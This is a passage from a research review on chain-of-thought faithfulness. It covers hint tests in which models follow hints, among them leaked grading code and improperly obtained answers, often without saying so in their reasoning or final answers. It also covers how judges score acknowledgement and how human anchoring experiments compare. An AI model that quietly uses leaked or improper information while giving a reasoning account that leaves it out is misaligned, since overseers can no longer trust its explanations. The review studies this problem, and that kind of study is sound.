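The correction can be far off when the hint is right, because chance switches aren't spread evenly across the options. A right hint can only cause a switch on a question the model first got wrong, and the model will often get such a question right on a second attempt without the hint. Suppose there are 100 of these questions, and the model would get 30 right on a second attempt without the hint. With the hint, it switches to the right answer on 60 and to the other two options on 10, and it acknowledges the hint 20 times. The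 formula attributes only 5 of the 60 switches to chance and gives a score of 36%. If chance accounts for 30 of them, the hint caused only 30, and the score should be 67%.

Evaluators can avoid this by choosing different questions. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints, and only on questions the model answers correctly without a hint. Its questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

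### Tests on more models

*Lie to Me* extended the test to 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and only wrong hints. Depending on the model, they switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of runs. They acknowledged 70% of the hints they followed, ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this variation. Two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, acknowledged 56% and 81%. In both model families where Young could compare an older and a newer model, the newer one acknowledged more.

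Young had expected models to acknowledge the less obvious hints least, but they most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking a rule, and least often those that appealed to an expert or to the model's own earlier answer. The low rate for expert hints counts against the prediction that models would readily acknowledge a professor's opinion. The results also give no sign that models leave out improper hints as an embarrassed person might, though R1's 19% in the original study points the other way. Young's wording may account for some of the difference, since his version of the unauthorized-access hint explicitly instructs the model to use the information.

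A user who sees only the final answer will learn much less than one who also reads the chain of thought. When Young searched for words connected with the hint, he found them in about 87% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Lie to Me* describes this as suppression, but a word count can't establish that, because an answer is normally a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning, not just the hint.

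*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 medical exam questions, with a hint stating that a particular option, such as B, was correct. When the hint was wrong, the models switched to the hinted answer on 72% to 82% of the questions. Claude 4.1 Opus mentioned the hint in about half of the wrong-hint cases, while ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. The models followed the hint far more often than those in *Lie to Me*, probably because a bare statement of the correct answer sounds as if it comes from whoever set the question. The study also tried worked examples whose correct answer was always B, but these hardly affected the models' choices, so they couldn't show whether the models would have acknowledged such a pattern.

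The broadest test is a 2026 replication of Chen and colleagues' study, which covered thirty models, ten of them versions of Claude. Every model still followed hints, and followed correct hints more often than incorrect ones. These results contradict statements in three of Anthropic's system cards, which describe the company's tests of its models. In the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 used hints much less than earlier models and in some settings "essentially not at all". In the September card for Sonnet 4.5, it wrote that it had no viable test dedicated to faithfulness, because recent models no longer showed the misbehaviour the old tests relied on. It repeated this in the October card for Haiku 4.5.

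Anthropic was right that newer Claude models follow hints less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and a user's opinion had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5. But leaked grading code still had a large effect on Sonnet 4.5, and the model followed the black-square pattern on 24% of the questions where a wrong hint could have changed its answer. The decline also hasn't been steady, since Claude Fable 5 followed wrong hints more often than any other Claude model in the replication. Evaluators can therefore still run the test, but they may need more questions or harder ones to collect enough cases where the model follows the hint.

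Among the other twenty models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had some of the highest rates of following wrong hints and rarely acknowledged them. However, the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models show only a summary of their reasoning, which may leave out a hint that the full text acknowledges. Summarizing alone does not explain why the GPT-5.6 models acknowledged hints so rarely, because GPT-5 also shows only a summary and acknowledged hints fairly often. But OpenAI might have changed how it produces the summaries between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6, and outsiders cannot check.

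### How the judge affects the score

All these rates depend on a judge, usually another language model, that reads the chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 followed hints from *Lie to Me*. A search for 38 word patterns that signal acknowledgement gave a rate of 74%. The rate rose to 83% when a panel of three language models also reviewed the passages the search did not flag. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, the rate was 70%.

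The methods disagreed most on the cases with the professor. The search and panel together found acknowledgements in 97% of those cases, and Sonnet found them in 54%. Of the 2,034 cases, the search and panel counted 883 as acknowledgements that Sonnet did not, and the reverse happened in only 2. Young measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The two methods gave the same verdict in 56.5% of the cases, but two judges who said yes at random 97% and 54% of the time would agree in about 53.7%. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, (56.5 − 53.7) ÷ (100 − 53.7), or 0.06.

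This partly restores support for the prediction about professors. The models almost always mentioned the professor, as expected with such a conspicuous hint, but in Sonnet's judgment they often did not credit the professor's opinion with a role in reaching the answer. People show the same pattern when they notice a factor but deny that it mattered.

The choice of judge also changes which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the search and panel but seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. These reversals make it hard to accept the claim in *Lie to Me* that the rankings are stable across the two methods.

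Published estimates of how often DeepSeek R1 acknowledges hints differ widely. Chen and colleagues reported 39%, while Young obtained 75% with Sonnet and 95% with the search and panel. The thirty-model replication came close to 39% when Claude 3 Opus was the judge, but found far more acknowledgement when Claude Opus 4.8 read the same transcripts. The choice of judge therefore probably explains much of the disagreement. It cannot explain all of it, because R1 also followed wrong hints much less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and identifying the option a model chose doesn't require a judge. The replication got similar results from two companies that host R1, so a faulty copy of the model is a less likely explanation.

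One of R1's transcripts shows why two judges can disagree. An 87-year-old patient understands her situation and refuses insulin, and leaked grading code indicates that the doctor should ask a court to appoint a guardian. R1's reasoning repeatedly favours respecting her refusal. It also keeps returning to the code, and at one point settles on following it before concluding again that the doctor should respect the refusal. The final answer is nevertheless to seek a guardian, supported by a new argument about her age and isolation that doesn't mention the code. Opus 4.8 counted the transcript as an acknowledgement, but Claude 3 Opus did not. The text gives some support to both verdicts, although the final answer alone gives no sign that the code was involved.

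A judge can agree with human readers most of the time and still be poor at identifying acknowledgements. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, the judge agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% of the time. But by those labels, only 36% of the passages it marked as acknowledging the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the passages that did. These figures imply that about 16% of the passages acknowledged the hint, so a judge that always said no would have agreed with the researchers about 84% of the time.

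### Why models acknowledge wrong hints more often

All thirty models in the replication acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. An earlier study of R1 by Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers, summarized in *Lie to Me*, found a larger difference on 445 logic puzzles. R1 reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

Nisbett and Wilson's account predicts that models will name wrong hints more often than right ones, because a right answer usually has good arguments in its favour. A model given a right hint may find those arguments, accept them and not register that the hint led it there. A wrong hint conflicts with the model's own reasoning, so the model has to give some reason for abandoning the answer it was heading towards.

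Alternatively, the models may report both kinds of hint equally well, and the judge may be unable to tell whether a model used a right hint or merely agreed with it. In another of R1's transcripts, the question is whether a court would hear evidence of an oral agreement that contradicts a written contract, and the metadata gives the right answer. R1 works through the legal rule at length and writes that the metadata confirms its conclusion. Claude 3 Opus counted this as an acknowledgement, but Opus 4.8 did not, on the grounds that the legal analysis would have led to the same answer without the hint. R1 had in fact got this question wrong without the hint, but the judge could not take that into account because its instructions did not include the unhinted answer.

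When the judge only has to say whether the chain of thought mentions the hint, the gap shrinks from 34 points to 21 but persists in all thirty models. The judge's difficulty in telling whether a model used a hint or merely agreed with it therefore seems to explain part of the gap, but the models also mention right hints less often than wrong ones.

Some of the remaining difference may come from questions the model would have got right on a second attempt. The replication checked this separately by asking each missed question without a hint five times in total and dropping any that the model ever got right. This removed about 41% of the questions and reduced the original gap from 34 points to 19. Some questions the model can solve would still remain, because a model that solves a question one time in ten will miss it five times in a row 59% of the time. Nobody has reported the gap with both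 corrections applied. If their effects added up, about six points would be left, but they probably overlap, because a model that solves a question unaided has less reason to mention the hint.

Question difficulty could explain some of the rest of the gap. Hints toward the right answer count only on questions the model first got wrong, which are mostly the harder ones, and Chen and colleagues found that models acknowledge hints less on harder questions. An evaluator could remove this difference by using only questions the model first got wrong and pointing some hints at the right answer and others at a different wrong answer. Until someone does this, the gap is only suggestive evidence for Nisbett and Wilson's account.

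Whatever the cause of this gap, tests that use only wrong hints, such as *Lie to Me* and *CRoS*, probably overstate how often models acknowledge the help they receive. Wrong hints also give an attentive reader the best chance of noticing a problem even if the model doesn't acknowledge the hint.

### Whether an omitted hint makes the reasoning unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to the usual interpretation of these results because any explanation in words leaves out most of what happened inside the model. A chain of thought that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete without being false. Luo and colleagues similarly call an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. Hint tests detect only incompleteness, whereas the readers of the Updike passage who cited the messy crib as an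 influence gave unsound explanations.

To support the objection, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* sampled many responses to each hinted question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* responses that followed the hint would acknowledge it. With the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% at 16 responses for a small Gemma model but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. With the black-square or metadata hints, extra samples made little difference for any of the three.

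A model can reach the high figure while rarely acknowledging the hint. If it does so in only 10% of its responses, the chance of at least one acknowledgement in 16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. But a person relying on the chain of thought normally sees one response, which would leave the hint unacknowledged 90% of the time. The contrast between hints is more informative. It suggests that these models can acknowledge a professor's influence but rarely or never acknowledge that of a pattern of squares, which fits the human evidence about incidental features. A hint that the model doesn't name can still affect its answer by changing the reasoning it writes down.

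Instructions can also alter what the models report. Luo and colleagues told two models to ignore any opinion the user expressed and to decide on the evidence alone. The normalized score fell from 22.5% to 1.9% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 12% to zero for Gemma-4-12B. The models may have taken the instruction to mean that they should not admit to using the opinion. Or they may have noticed the opinion's influence more often and resisted it, so that they switched answers mostly when they had not noticed it. Either change would lower the score, so the score cannot show which one occurred.

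### When a hint is legitimate evidence

A professor's opinion is evidence, so a model that follows it is not necessarily contaminated in Wilson and Brekke's sense, which requires the influence to be unwanted. To find out whether a model gives a source too much weight, a researcher needs a standard for how much weight the source deserves.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, derive one from probability theory. Suppose a source names the correct option with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. The source then names A with probability *r* if A is correct and (1 − *r*)/3 if A is wrong. A reader who believes this description and hears the source name A should multiply the odds on A by the ratio of the two, 3*r*/(1 − *r*).

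A recommendation from a source that is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds of the recommended option by 7, which raises a probability of 20% to 64%. A source that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, so its recommendation should not change the probability. If the source is right less than 25% of the time, its recommendation should lower the probability.

Guo and colleagues tested small reasoning models against this standard, typically running each question hundreds of times to measure how the probability of each answer changed. They attributed hints to a professor, a friend or a dog. The professor had the most influence, and the friend and the dog had about as much influence as each other. In Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, the dog's opinion multiplied the odds on the hinted option by at least seven on average, which would be appropriate for a source that is right about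 71% of the time.

Both models moved towards the hinted option even when the prompt said that the source was right 25% of the time, or never. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should increase the hint's effect on the odds of choosing that option by a factor of about 360, but the measured factor was about 4 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. A hint described as coming from a malicious actor trying to mislead the model still multiplied the odds by about 1.6. Telling the models that the answer was not A did move them away from A, so they understood a direct denial. These models have only a few billion parameters, and much larger ones may judge sources better.

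This excess weight is a better candidate for contamination than hint-following itself, but a model may still acknowledge it. In one chain of thought, Qwen wrote "I must trust the Dog's intuition", acknowledging an influence that no sensible standard would permit. A leaked answer key is the opposite case because it is excellent evidence. A model that follows it uses information without permission but does not misjudge how reliable that information is.

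Acknowledging a hint is useful even when following it is reasonable. Suppose a patient mentions that her doctor suspects a particular disease, and the model agrees. If the model agrees because of the doctor's opinion but its explanation discusses only her symptoms, she will believe she has two independent opinions when she has one. Like the teacher in Fath's example, she would count the same evidence twice.

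## Random numbers: warnings, self-reports and restating the anchor

It is hard to say when a patient or a model has given too much weight to a doctor's opinion, because the opinion deserves some, but any weight given to a random number is too much. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for the exact percentage. The median answer was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. The number on the wheel is called an anchor, and its influence on the estimate is called the anchoring effect.

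Researchers often measure the effect by dividing the gap between the two estimates by the gap between the two anchors. For the wheel this is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36. A value of 0 means people ignored the anchor, and a value of 1 means their estimates moved as far as the anchor did. In 1995 Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman asked some people whether the Mississippi River was longer or shorter than 70 miles, and asked others the same question with 2,000 miles. The median estimates of its length were 300 and 1,500 miles, which gives 0.62.

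### A prize and several warnings

*A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) used anchoring to test Wilson and Brekke's 1994 account of mental contamination. In most of its experiments, students at the University of Virginia guessed how many physicians the local phone book listed. Before guessing, many of them copied down a supposedly random ID number, always between 1928 and 1935, and judged whether it was higher or lower than the number of physicians. The researchers left out students who thought they knew a lot about the topic.

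One experiment tested whether an incentive would help people avoid the anchor. Each of the 58 students could win a dinner for two by giving the most accurate answer to one question. For half of them the question was the number of physicians, and for the other half it was the number of rice varieties grown in the world. The anchor strongly raised estimates of the number of physicians, and there was no sign that offering the prize for that question reduced the effect. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction.

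The prize did change what students said about the anchor. They rated its influence on a nine-point scale, where 5 meant no effect and higher numbers meant it had raised the estimate. Students competing on the number of physicians gave average ratings of 5.18 for themselves and 5.63 for other people, while those competing on rice gave 5.75 for themselves and 5.33 for others. Trying to be accurate therefore seems to have made students feel less influenced than other people without making them any less influenced. Something similar may have happened when Luo and colleagues told models to ignore the user's opinion and acknowledgements almost disappeared.

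The experiment on warnings was larger, with 408 students. The warnings said that a number in someone's head can affect their later answers, and asked students not to let this happen. The warnings differed in what they said about the direction of the effect and in when students read them. The table gives the average estimates for five of the groups.

| What students read | When they read it | Average number of physicians |
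|---|---|---|
| No anchor and no warning | – | 219 |
| Large numbers lower later estimates (false) | Before the anchor | 641 |
| Large numbers raise later estimates | Before the anchor | 487 |
| The ID number may raise later estimates | Before the anchor | 539 |
| The ID number may raise later estimates | After copying the anchor | 501 |

Other students read a warning that didn't say in which direction the anchor would shift their estimates, or read a warning only after comparing the anchor with the number of physicians. Another group gave an estimate, then read the warning and could revise it. Every group with an anchor gave significantly higher estimates than the group without one, and the anchored groups did not differ significantly from each other.

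The warnings still had some effect. The students who could revise their estimates lowered them from an average of 745, though not by enough. Those who read the false warning guessed higher than the three groups in the table who read a true one, and the difference was significant when Wilson and colleagues tested it specifically. Students may have been obeying the warning instead of trying to undo a bias. Wilson and colleagues thought this unlikely because the answers were anonymous, but a cooperative student might follow a suggestion even anonymously.

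By a rough calculation, students who knew the right direction removed less than a fifth of the anchor's influence, assuming that the true and false warnings moved estimates equally far in opposite directions. The three groups with a true warning averaged 509, and the midpoint between 509 and 641 is 575, so each warning moved estimates by about 66. The anchor raised them by about 356, from 219 to 575.

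This is the undercorrection that Wilson and Brekke's account predicts. The students knew about the bias, had been asked to avoid it and could write down any number. Some also knew its direction, but none knew its size, and most people find it hard to believe that an ID number could change their estimate by several hundred.

### What people said about the anchor

Wilson and colleagues collected ratings of influence in four experiments, two of which remain to be described. In one, students inspected the ID number in ways that took less attention, such as checking the colour of the ink, or more, such as comparing the number with 1920. In the other, students copied one or five pages of numbers for a supposed study of handwriting, then estimated how many current students at the university would get cancer within 40 years.

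| Experiment | Influence on oneself | Influence on others | Correlation between rated influence on oneself and estimate | Average estimate of those who reported no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting an ID number | 5.22 | 5.43 | 0.30 | 322, against 221 with no anchor |
| Copying numbers | 5.15 | 5.74 | 0.21 | 3,110 after five pages, against 1,402 after one |
| Prize for the anchored question | 5.18 | 5.63 | 0.31 for both prize groups together | Too few people to say |
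| Prize for another question | 5.75 | 5.33 | As above | Too few people to say |
| Warnings | 5.23 | 5.53 | 0.26 | 365, against 219 with no anchor |

When students inspected an ID number, 79% said it had no effect on their answer, and 86% said the same of the numbers they copied. In the prize experiment, only 5 of 22 students (23%) reported no effect. All 22 had compared the anchor with the number of physicians, so they had consciously considered it as a possible answer. The difference fits the prediction that people report best on what they deliberately think about, although a sample of 22 is weak evidence.

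In the warnings experiment, people who rated the anchor's influence higher also tended to give higher estimates. Yet those who reported no effect still guessed 146 more physicians than people who had seen no anchor. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose ten students would each have guessed 220 without the anchor.

| What the student says | Estimates with the anchor | Average |
|---|---|---|
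| It had no effect | 220, 220, 220, 320, 520, 720 | 370 |
| It raised my estimate | 220, 320, 620, 820 | 495 |

The students' reports are somewhat informative. Three of the four who said they were influenced had been, compared with three of the six who said they weren't, and the correlation between report and estimate is 0.28. But a researcher who believed the denials and kept only those six answers would get an average of 370, which is 150 too high. An evaluator could make the same mistake by discarding every run in which a model acknowledges a hint and treating the rest as free of its influence.

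The real correlation may be even weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. Wilson and colleagues point out that a student who notices that her estimate is high may simply infer that the anchor raised it. The correlation also compares students' reports with their estimates, not with the anchor's influence, because nobody knows what each student would have guessed without the anchor. A student who already believed that the town had 800 physicians would give a high estimate regardless of her ID number. This problem is hard to solve with people, because psychologists have had little success measuring how susceptible a particular person is to anchoring. It is easier to solve with models, because an evaluator can collect their answers without the anchor.

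The warnings convinced students that other people were susceptible. Students who read the warning after comparing the anchor or giving an estimate rated the anchor's influence on others at about 6, while those who read the false warning rated it at 4.92. Students' ratings of the anchor's influence on themselves did not differ significantly between warnings. This is another case of the bias blind spot, and it suggests that a warning can teach people that a bias exists without making them report it in their own judgment.

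### Which anchoring effects have replicated

Anchoring is one of the most dependable findings in psychology when people have to compare the anchor with the thing they are estimating. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remained large after correcting for publication bias. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014) repeated 13 psychological experiments with 6,344 participants and consistently replicated ten effects. FORRT's public record of replications, in its entry *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, lists Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchoring experiment as one of the successes.

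The results are much worse for incidental anchors, which are numbers that people merely happen to see. In a 2008 study, people thought a football player was more likely to make a tackle when his shirt number was 94 than when it was 54. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors* lists two failed replications. One found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 in the original. The other, *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers’ Price Estimations?*, found no significant effect of incidental numbers in three experiments, but found robust anchoring when people answered a comparison question. In two large replications listed in FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, numbers flashed too briefly to see also failed to influence estimates.

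Publication bias probably explains why incidental anchoring once looked real. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) reanalysed the published tests and found that 73% reported a significant effect, although only about 6% would be expected to, given their statistical power. Correcting for this bias brought the estimated effect close to zero.

These failures cast more doubt on some findings from the 1996 experiments than on others. The weakest anchors, such as an ID number whose ink colour students had to check, were close to incidental, and copying five pages of numbers had a small effect. The findings about the prize and the warnings are more secure, because every anchored student in those experiments made an explicit comparison.

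*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a later preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, also found that incentives had a small effect on anchoring or none. The evidence on warnings is less consistent. *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2024) reported three replications with 657 participants and found no evidence that forewarning changed the size of the effect. The replications included anchors that people supply themselves, such as the nine months of a human pregnancy when the question is about an animal's. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists another replication, from 2021, that found evidence against any benefit of forewarning for anchors of this kind. The metastudy found that debiasing reduced anchoring, but debiasing can involve more than a warning, such as asking people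 to think of reasons why the anchor is wrong.

Anchoring may be less stable outside factual questions. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) reviewed 53 studies of how much people would pay for something or accept to give it up in *Anchoring in Economics*. They note that early studies found strong and consistent anchoring, while later ones found weaker and less consistent effects.

### Anchors in language models

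Irrelevant numbers influence language models too. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, gave four small open models 100 factual questions with nine numerical options each. Before each question, they put a low or high number in a sentence about a slot machine. For a question whose answer was 27 days, the numbers were 15 and 49. A control version replaced the number with a string of X's to separate the number's effect from that of mentioning a slot machine.

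All four models shifted their answers towards the anchor, whether it was high or low. Owusu and colleagues measured the shift in the average answer as a share of the range of options. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most susceptible model, high anchors raised the average answer by 20% of the range, which would be about seven days in the example. In the corresponding Llama model, high anchors raised it by only 2%.

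Numbers inside pictures can have a stronger effect. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) tested six models that accept images, using 700 images with a number from 0 to 10 embedded in each. These numbers explained 18% to 77% of the variation in the models' scores, depending on the model. Research on incidental anchors in people gives little reason to expect such large effects, so a number that people would disregard may still influence a model.

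The design of a test can affect whether it finds anchoring. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates this with 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment, which combine nine models with different system prompts, anchors, questions and rules for excluding extreme answers. A researcher could support quite different conclusions by trying several versions and publishing the most striking one.

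The classic experiments are a particular problem because models may have read about them in training. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) repeats the question about African countries with the original anchors, 10 and 65, but leaves it out of the overall results for this reason. The study also adds questions about other groups of countries and uses other pairs of anchors that are 55 points apart.

A model may also treat the anchor as evidence. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) addresses this by presenting the same number in two ways, as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and as a figure from a reliable reference source. A sensible model that is unsure of the answer should follow the reference source and ignore the generator. If it follows both equally, it fails to distinguish evidence from noise, much as the models that followed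 the dog's opinion did.

### More reasoning and a list of numbers

People often assume that biases come from fast, intuitive thinking and that slower reasoning can override them. If so, anchors should influence reasoning models less the longer they reason. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this on seven models in 12,350 calls. The models were a reasoning and a non-reasoning version each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, plus GPT-5.1, whose reasoning users can switch on and off.

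Each model read descriptions of management decisions and chose an answer from a scale of 7 or 11 options. There were five decisions for each of six biases, and each came in a plain version and one designed to induce the bias. With *n* options, the bias score is:

score = (average option in the biased version − average option in the plain version) ÷ (*n* − 1)

The score is positive when the model's answers shift in the direction that people's usually do. For example, on an 11-option scale, a model that averages option 5 without an anchor and option 6.6 with a high anchor scores 1.6 ÷ 10, or 0.16.

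That is almost exactly the average Kraishan found for anchoring, 0.163. Every model moved in the human direction, with scores from 0.11 to 0.20. Reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts across the six biases, and the biases did not reliably shrink as the models reasoned for longer.

The test covered a fairly narrow range of reasoning lengths. Kraishan asked for limits of up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), but GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero, and Claude averaged 620 at the highest limit. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model exceeded the lowest limit on most calls. No model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any item, so the results do not rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning.

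Kraishan also added an instruction to the anchoring prompts that told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The anchoring score fell on all five decisions, by between 0.004 and 0.036. The average fall was 0.015 (*p* = 0.057), which is about 9% of the effect, or 0.15 of an option on an 11-option scale. The score fell in five of the seven models but rose in DeepSeek-V3.

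Kraishan contrasts this with the failure of longer reasoning to reduce the bias, but a benefit as small as the instruction's could easily have gone unnoticed. Claude provides the cleanest test because its reasoning ranged from none to several hundred tokens. The published statistics for Claude are compatible with a fall of about 0.03 in the average size of its biases over that range, twice the instruction's effect of 0.015.

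Restating a number also only mentions it, without acknowledging its influence. Suppose a prompt contains a budget of 40 million dollars and an irrelevant anchor of 80%. A model could list both numbers whether it then followed the anchor, ignored it or overcorrected for it. A word search for the anchor would therefore show near-perfect acknowledgement in models whose anchoring had barely changed. Kraishan calls the instruction "verbalization", which is easy to confuse with acknowledgement because hint tests often use the same word for it.

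In Wilson and Brekke's terms, the instruction could at most make a model aware of the number. It does not include a warning that the number is irrelevant, a request to resist it or guidance on how far to adjust. The human experiments would even suggest the opposite result, since anchors had more effect on students who gave them more attention. Perhaps listing the numbers separates the anchor from the figures that matter, or perhaps any extra writing before the answer helps a little. An evaluator could distinguish these explanations by asking some models to restate every name in the prompt instead. To learn whether a model acknowledges the anchor's influence, the evaluator would have to ask a separate question, such as how the answer would have differed without the number, and check the reply against the unanchored answers.

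### Biases that run backwards

The other five biases in Kraishan's study did not follow the human pattern. The table gives their average scores, with that for anchoring.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Move estimates towards a number they have considered | +0.163 |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses | −0.336 |
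| Loss aversion | Give losses more weight than equal gains | −0.586 |
| Confirmation bias | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 |
| Escalation of commitment | Continue with a failing course because of what they have already invested | −0.070 |
| Availability | Judge events more likely when examples come easily to mind | −0.035 |

The reversal of the framing effect was statistically reliable. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment had negative average effects in all seven models, but each bias was tested on only five decisions, and results varied too much between decisions to rule out chance. Availability had no consistent effect. Earlier studies had mostly found that models share human biases, and Kraishan could not determine whether the difference came from the newer models, the choice of decisions or the scoring.

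Kraishan suggests that training models to give rational answers may have made them overcorrect for familiar biases. Kraishan also mentions a simpler explanation for the loss aversion scores, which is that someone who just chose the option with the higher expected value would score negative on these decisions. A score of zero therefore does not mean freedom from bias, and a strongly negative score may reflect good judgment. The same problem affects the finding that reasoning does not reduce bias, because that analysis counted any distance from zero as bias, and loss aversion had the largest average score of the six. The anchoring result does not have this problem if the anchors were as irrelevant as Kraishan intended.

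The models respond strongly to framing, but an evaluator who looked only for biases in the human direction would conclude that they resist it. Hint tests that count only switches to the hinted answer would similarly miss hints that push a model toward other answers. Asking a model whether it showed the usual human bias could also miss such an influence, because the model could correctly say no.

### Knowledge and confidence

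Wilson and colleagues found that knowledge protected people from anchors. They had 116 students draw a supposedly random number, which was always 1,930, from a bag and then estimate how many countries belonged to the United Nations. The number raised estimates only among less knowledgeable students. Knowledgeable students' estimates were fairly close to the true figure, then 159, presumably because they could recall an answer instead of constructing one.

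The measure of knowledge, however, was how much students thought they knew and how confident they were in their answer. The metastudy also found that people who thought they knew more were less susceptible. Results for real expertise are more mixed. *What have I just done?* (Cheek, Coe-Odess and Schwartz, 2015) reviews experiments in which Germans were less susceptible when judging prices in the currency they knew better, marks or euros. But estate agents, judges and doctors were susceptible in their own fields.

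Cheek and colleagues also found anchoring where people should have known the answer from experience. In one experiment, 109 people correctly solved 22 easy arithmetic problems and then estimated how many they had got right. Those who first considered whether the number was more or less than 33 gave an average estimate of 29, seven too many. Those who considered 11 gave an average of 16, as did people without an anchor. In another experiment, students who had just climbed 23 stairs estimated 28 after an anchor of 35 and 20 after an anchor of 11.

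A language model's confidence appears to affect its resistance to anchors more than its accuracy does. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier 2026 work by Owusu and Feldman, which found that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. Resistance to an anchor is therefore not evidence that the model knows the answer. The result is compatible with the 1996 finding, since the students' "knowledge" was partly their confidence.

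Part of the protection may be simple arithmetic. Suppose an anchor multiplies the odds of an option by seven, as a suggestion from a source that is right 70% of the time should. A model that gave the option a probability of 20% will now often choose it, while a model that gave it only 1% will now give it less than 7% and will nearly always answer as before. The anchor multiplied the odds by the same factor in both cases, but only the uncertain model changes its answer often enough for a hint test to detect the effect.

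Measurements by Owusu and colleagues show how large such a hidden effect can be. They subtracted the model's score for the option that matched the anchor from its score for the correct option. Each one-point drop in this difference multiplies the odds of the anchor option, relative to the correct one, by about 2.7. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, high anchors lowered the difference by 7.1 points on average, which typically multiplies those odds by more than a thousand. Yet the average answer moved by only a fifth of the range.

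If hints work the same way, they will change answers most often on questions where a model is unsure. Those are likely to include many of the harder questions, on which Chen and colleagues found that models acknowledge hints less often. Models would then be least likely to report a hint where it was most likely to change the answer. An evaluator could test this by asking each question many times without the hint and separating the questions that nearly always get the same answer from those whose answers vary. The evaluator could then compare how often the model follows hints, and how often it acknowledges them, in the two groups.

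## Influences that work by changing which reasons come to mind

Knowledgeable people may resist anchors because they can recall an answer instead of constructing one. Constructing an answer requires evidence, and an anchor may influence the answer by changing which evidence comes to mind. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, call this selective accessibility. If they are right, a person can describe her evidence honestly and accurately without mentioning the anchor that brought it to mind.

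Suppose an interviewer asks a woman whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, and then how long it is. On this account, she answers the first question by testing whether the river could be 3,000 miles long, so she looks for facts that fit. She pictures it running from the north of the United States to the south. She decides that 3,000 miles is too long, but she still has that picture in mind when she makes her own estimate, and she says 2,000. If the interviewer had asked about 200 miles, she might have pictured only the stretch through Louisiana and said 800.

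When asked for her reasons, she says that the river crosses the whole country. This is true and relevant, and she did base her estimate on it. Someone checking each of her reasons would find nothing wrong, because the distortion comes from the facts she did not think of. She would have to know which facts a different number would have brought to mind to notice the distortion.

### Tests of selective accessibility

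Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students about the dimensions of the Brandenburg Gate and Cologne Cathedral. Some students, for example, judged whether the gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, or than 25 metres, and then estimated either its height or its width. The higher anchor raised estimates by 1.75 standard deviations when both questions were about the same dimension, but by only 0.24 when they were about different ones. If the anchor had simply put a number into students' heads, it should have influenced either estimate, because both were in metres. Facts recalled about the gate's height, however, would have helped students little with its width.

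Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, offer a similar explanation, that people look for ways the target resembles the anchor and neglect the differences. They note that the result with the gate fits poorly with one from Wilson and colleagues' 1996 experiments. Wilson and colleagues had students compare an anchor with the number of physicians in a phone book, and the anchor also influenced the students' estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations.

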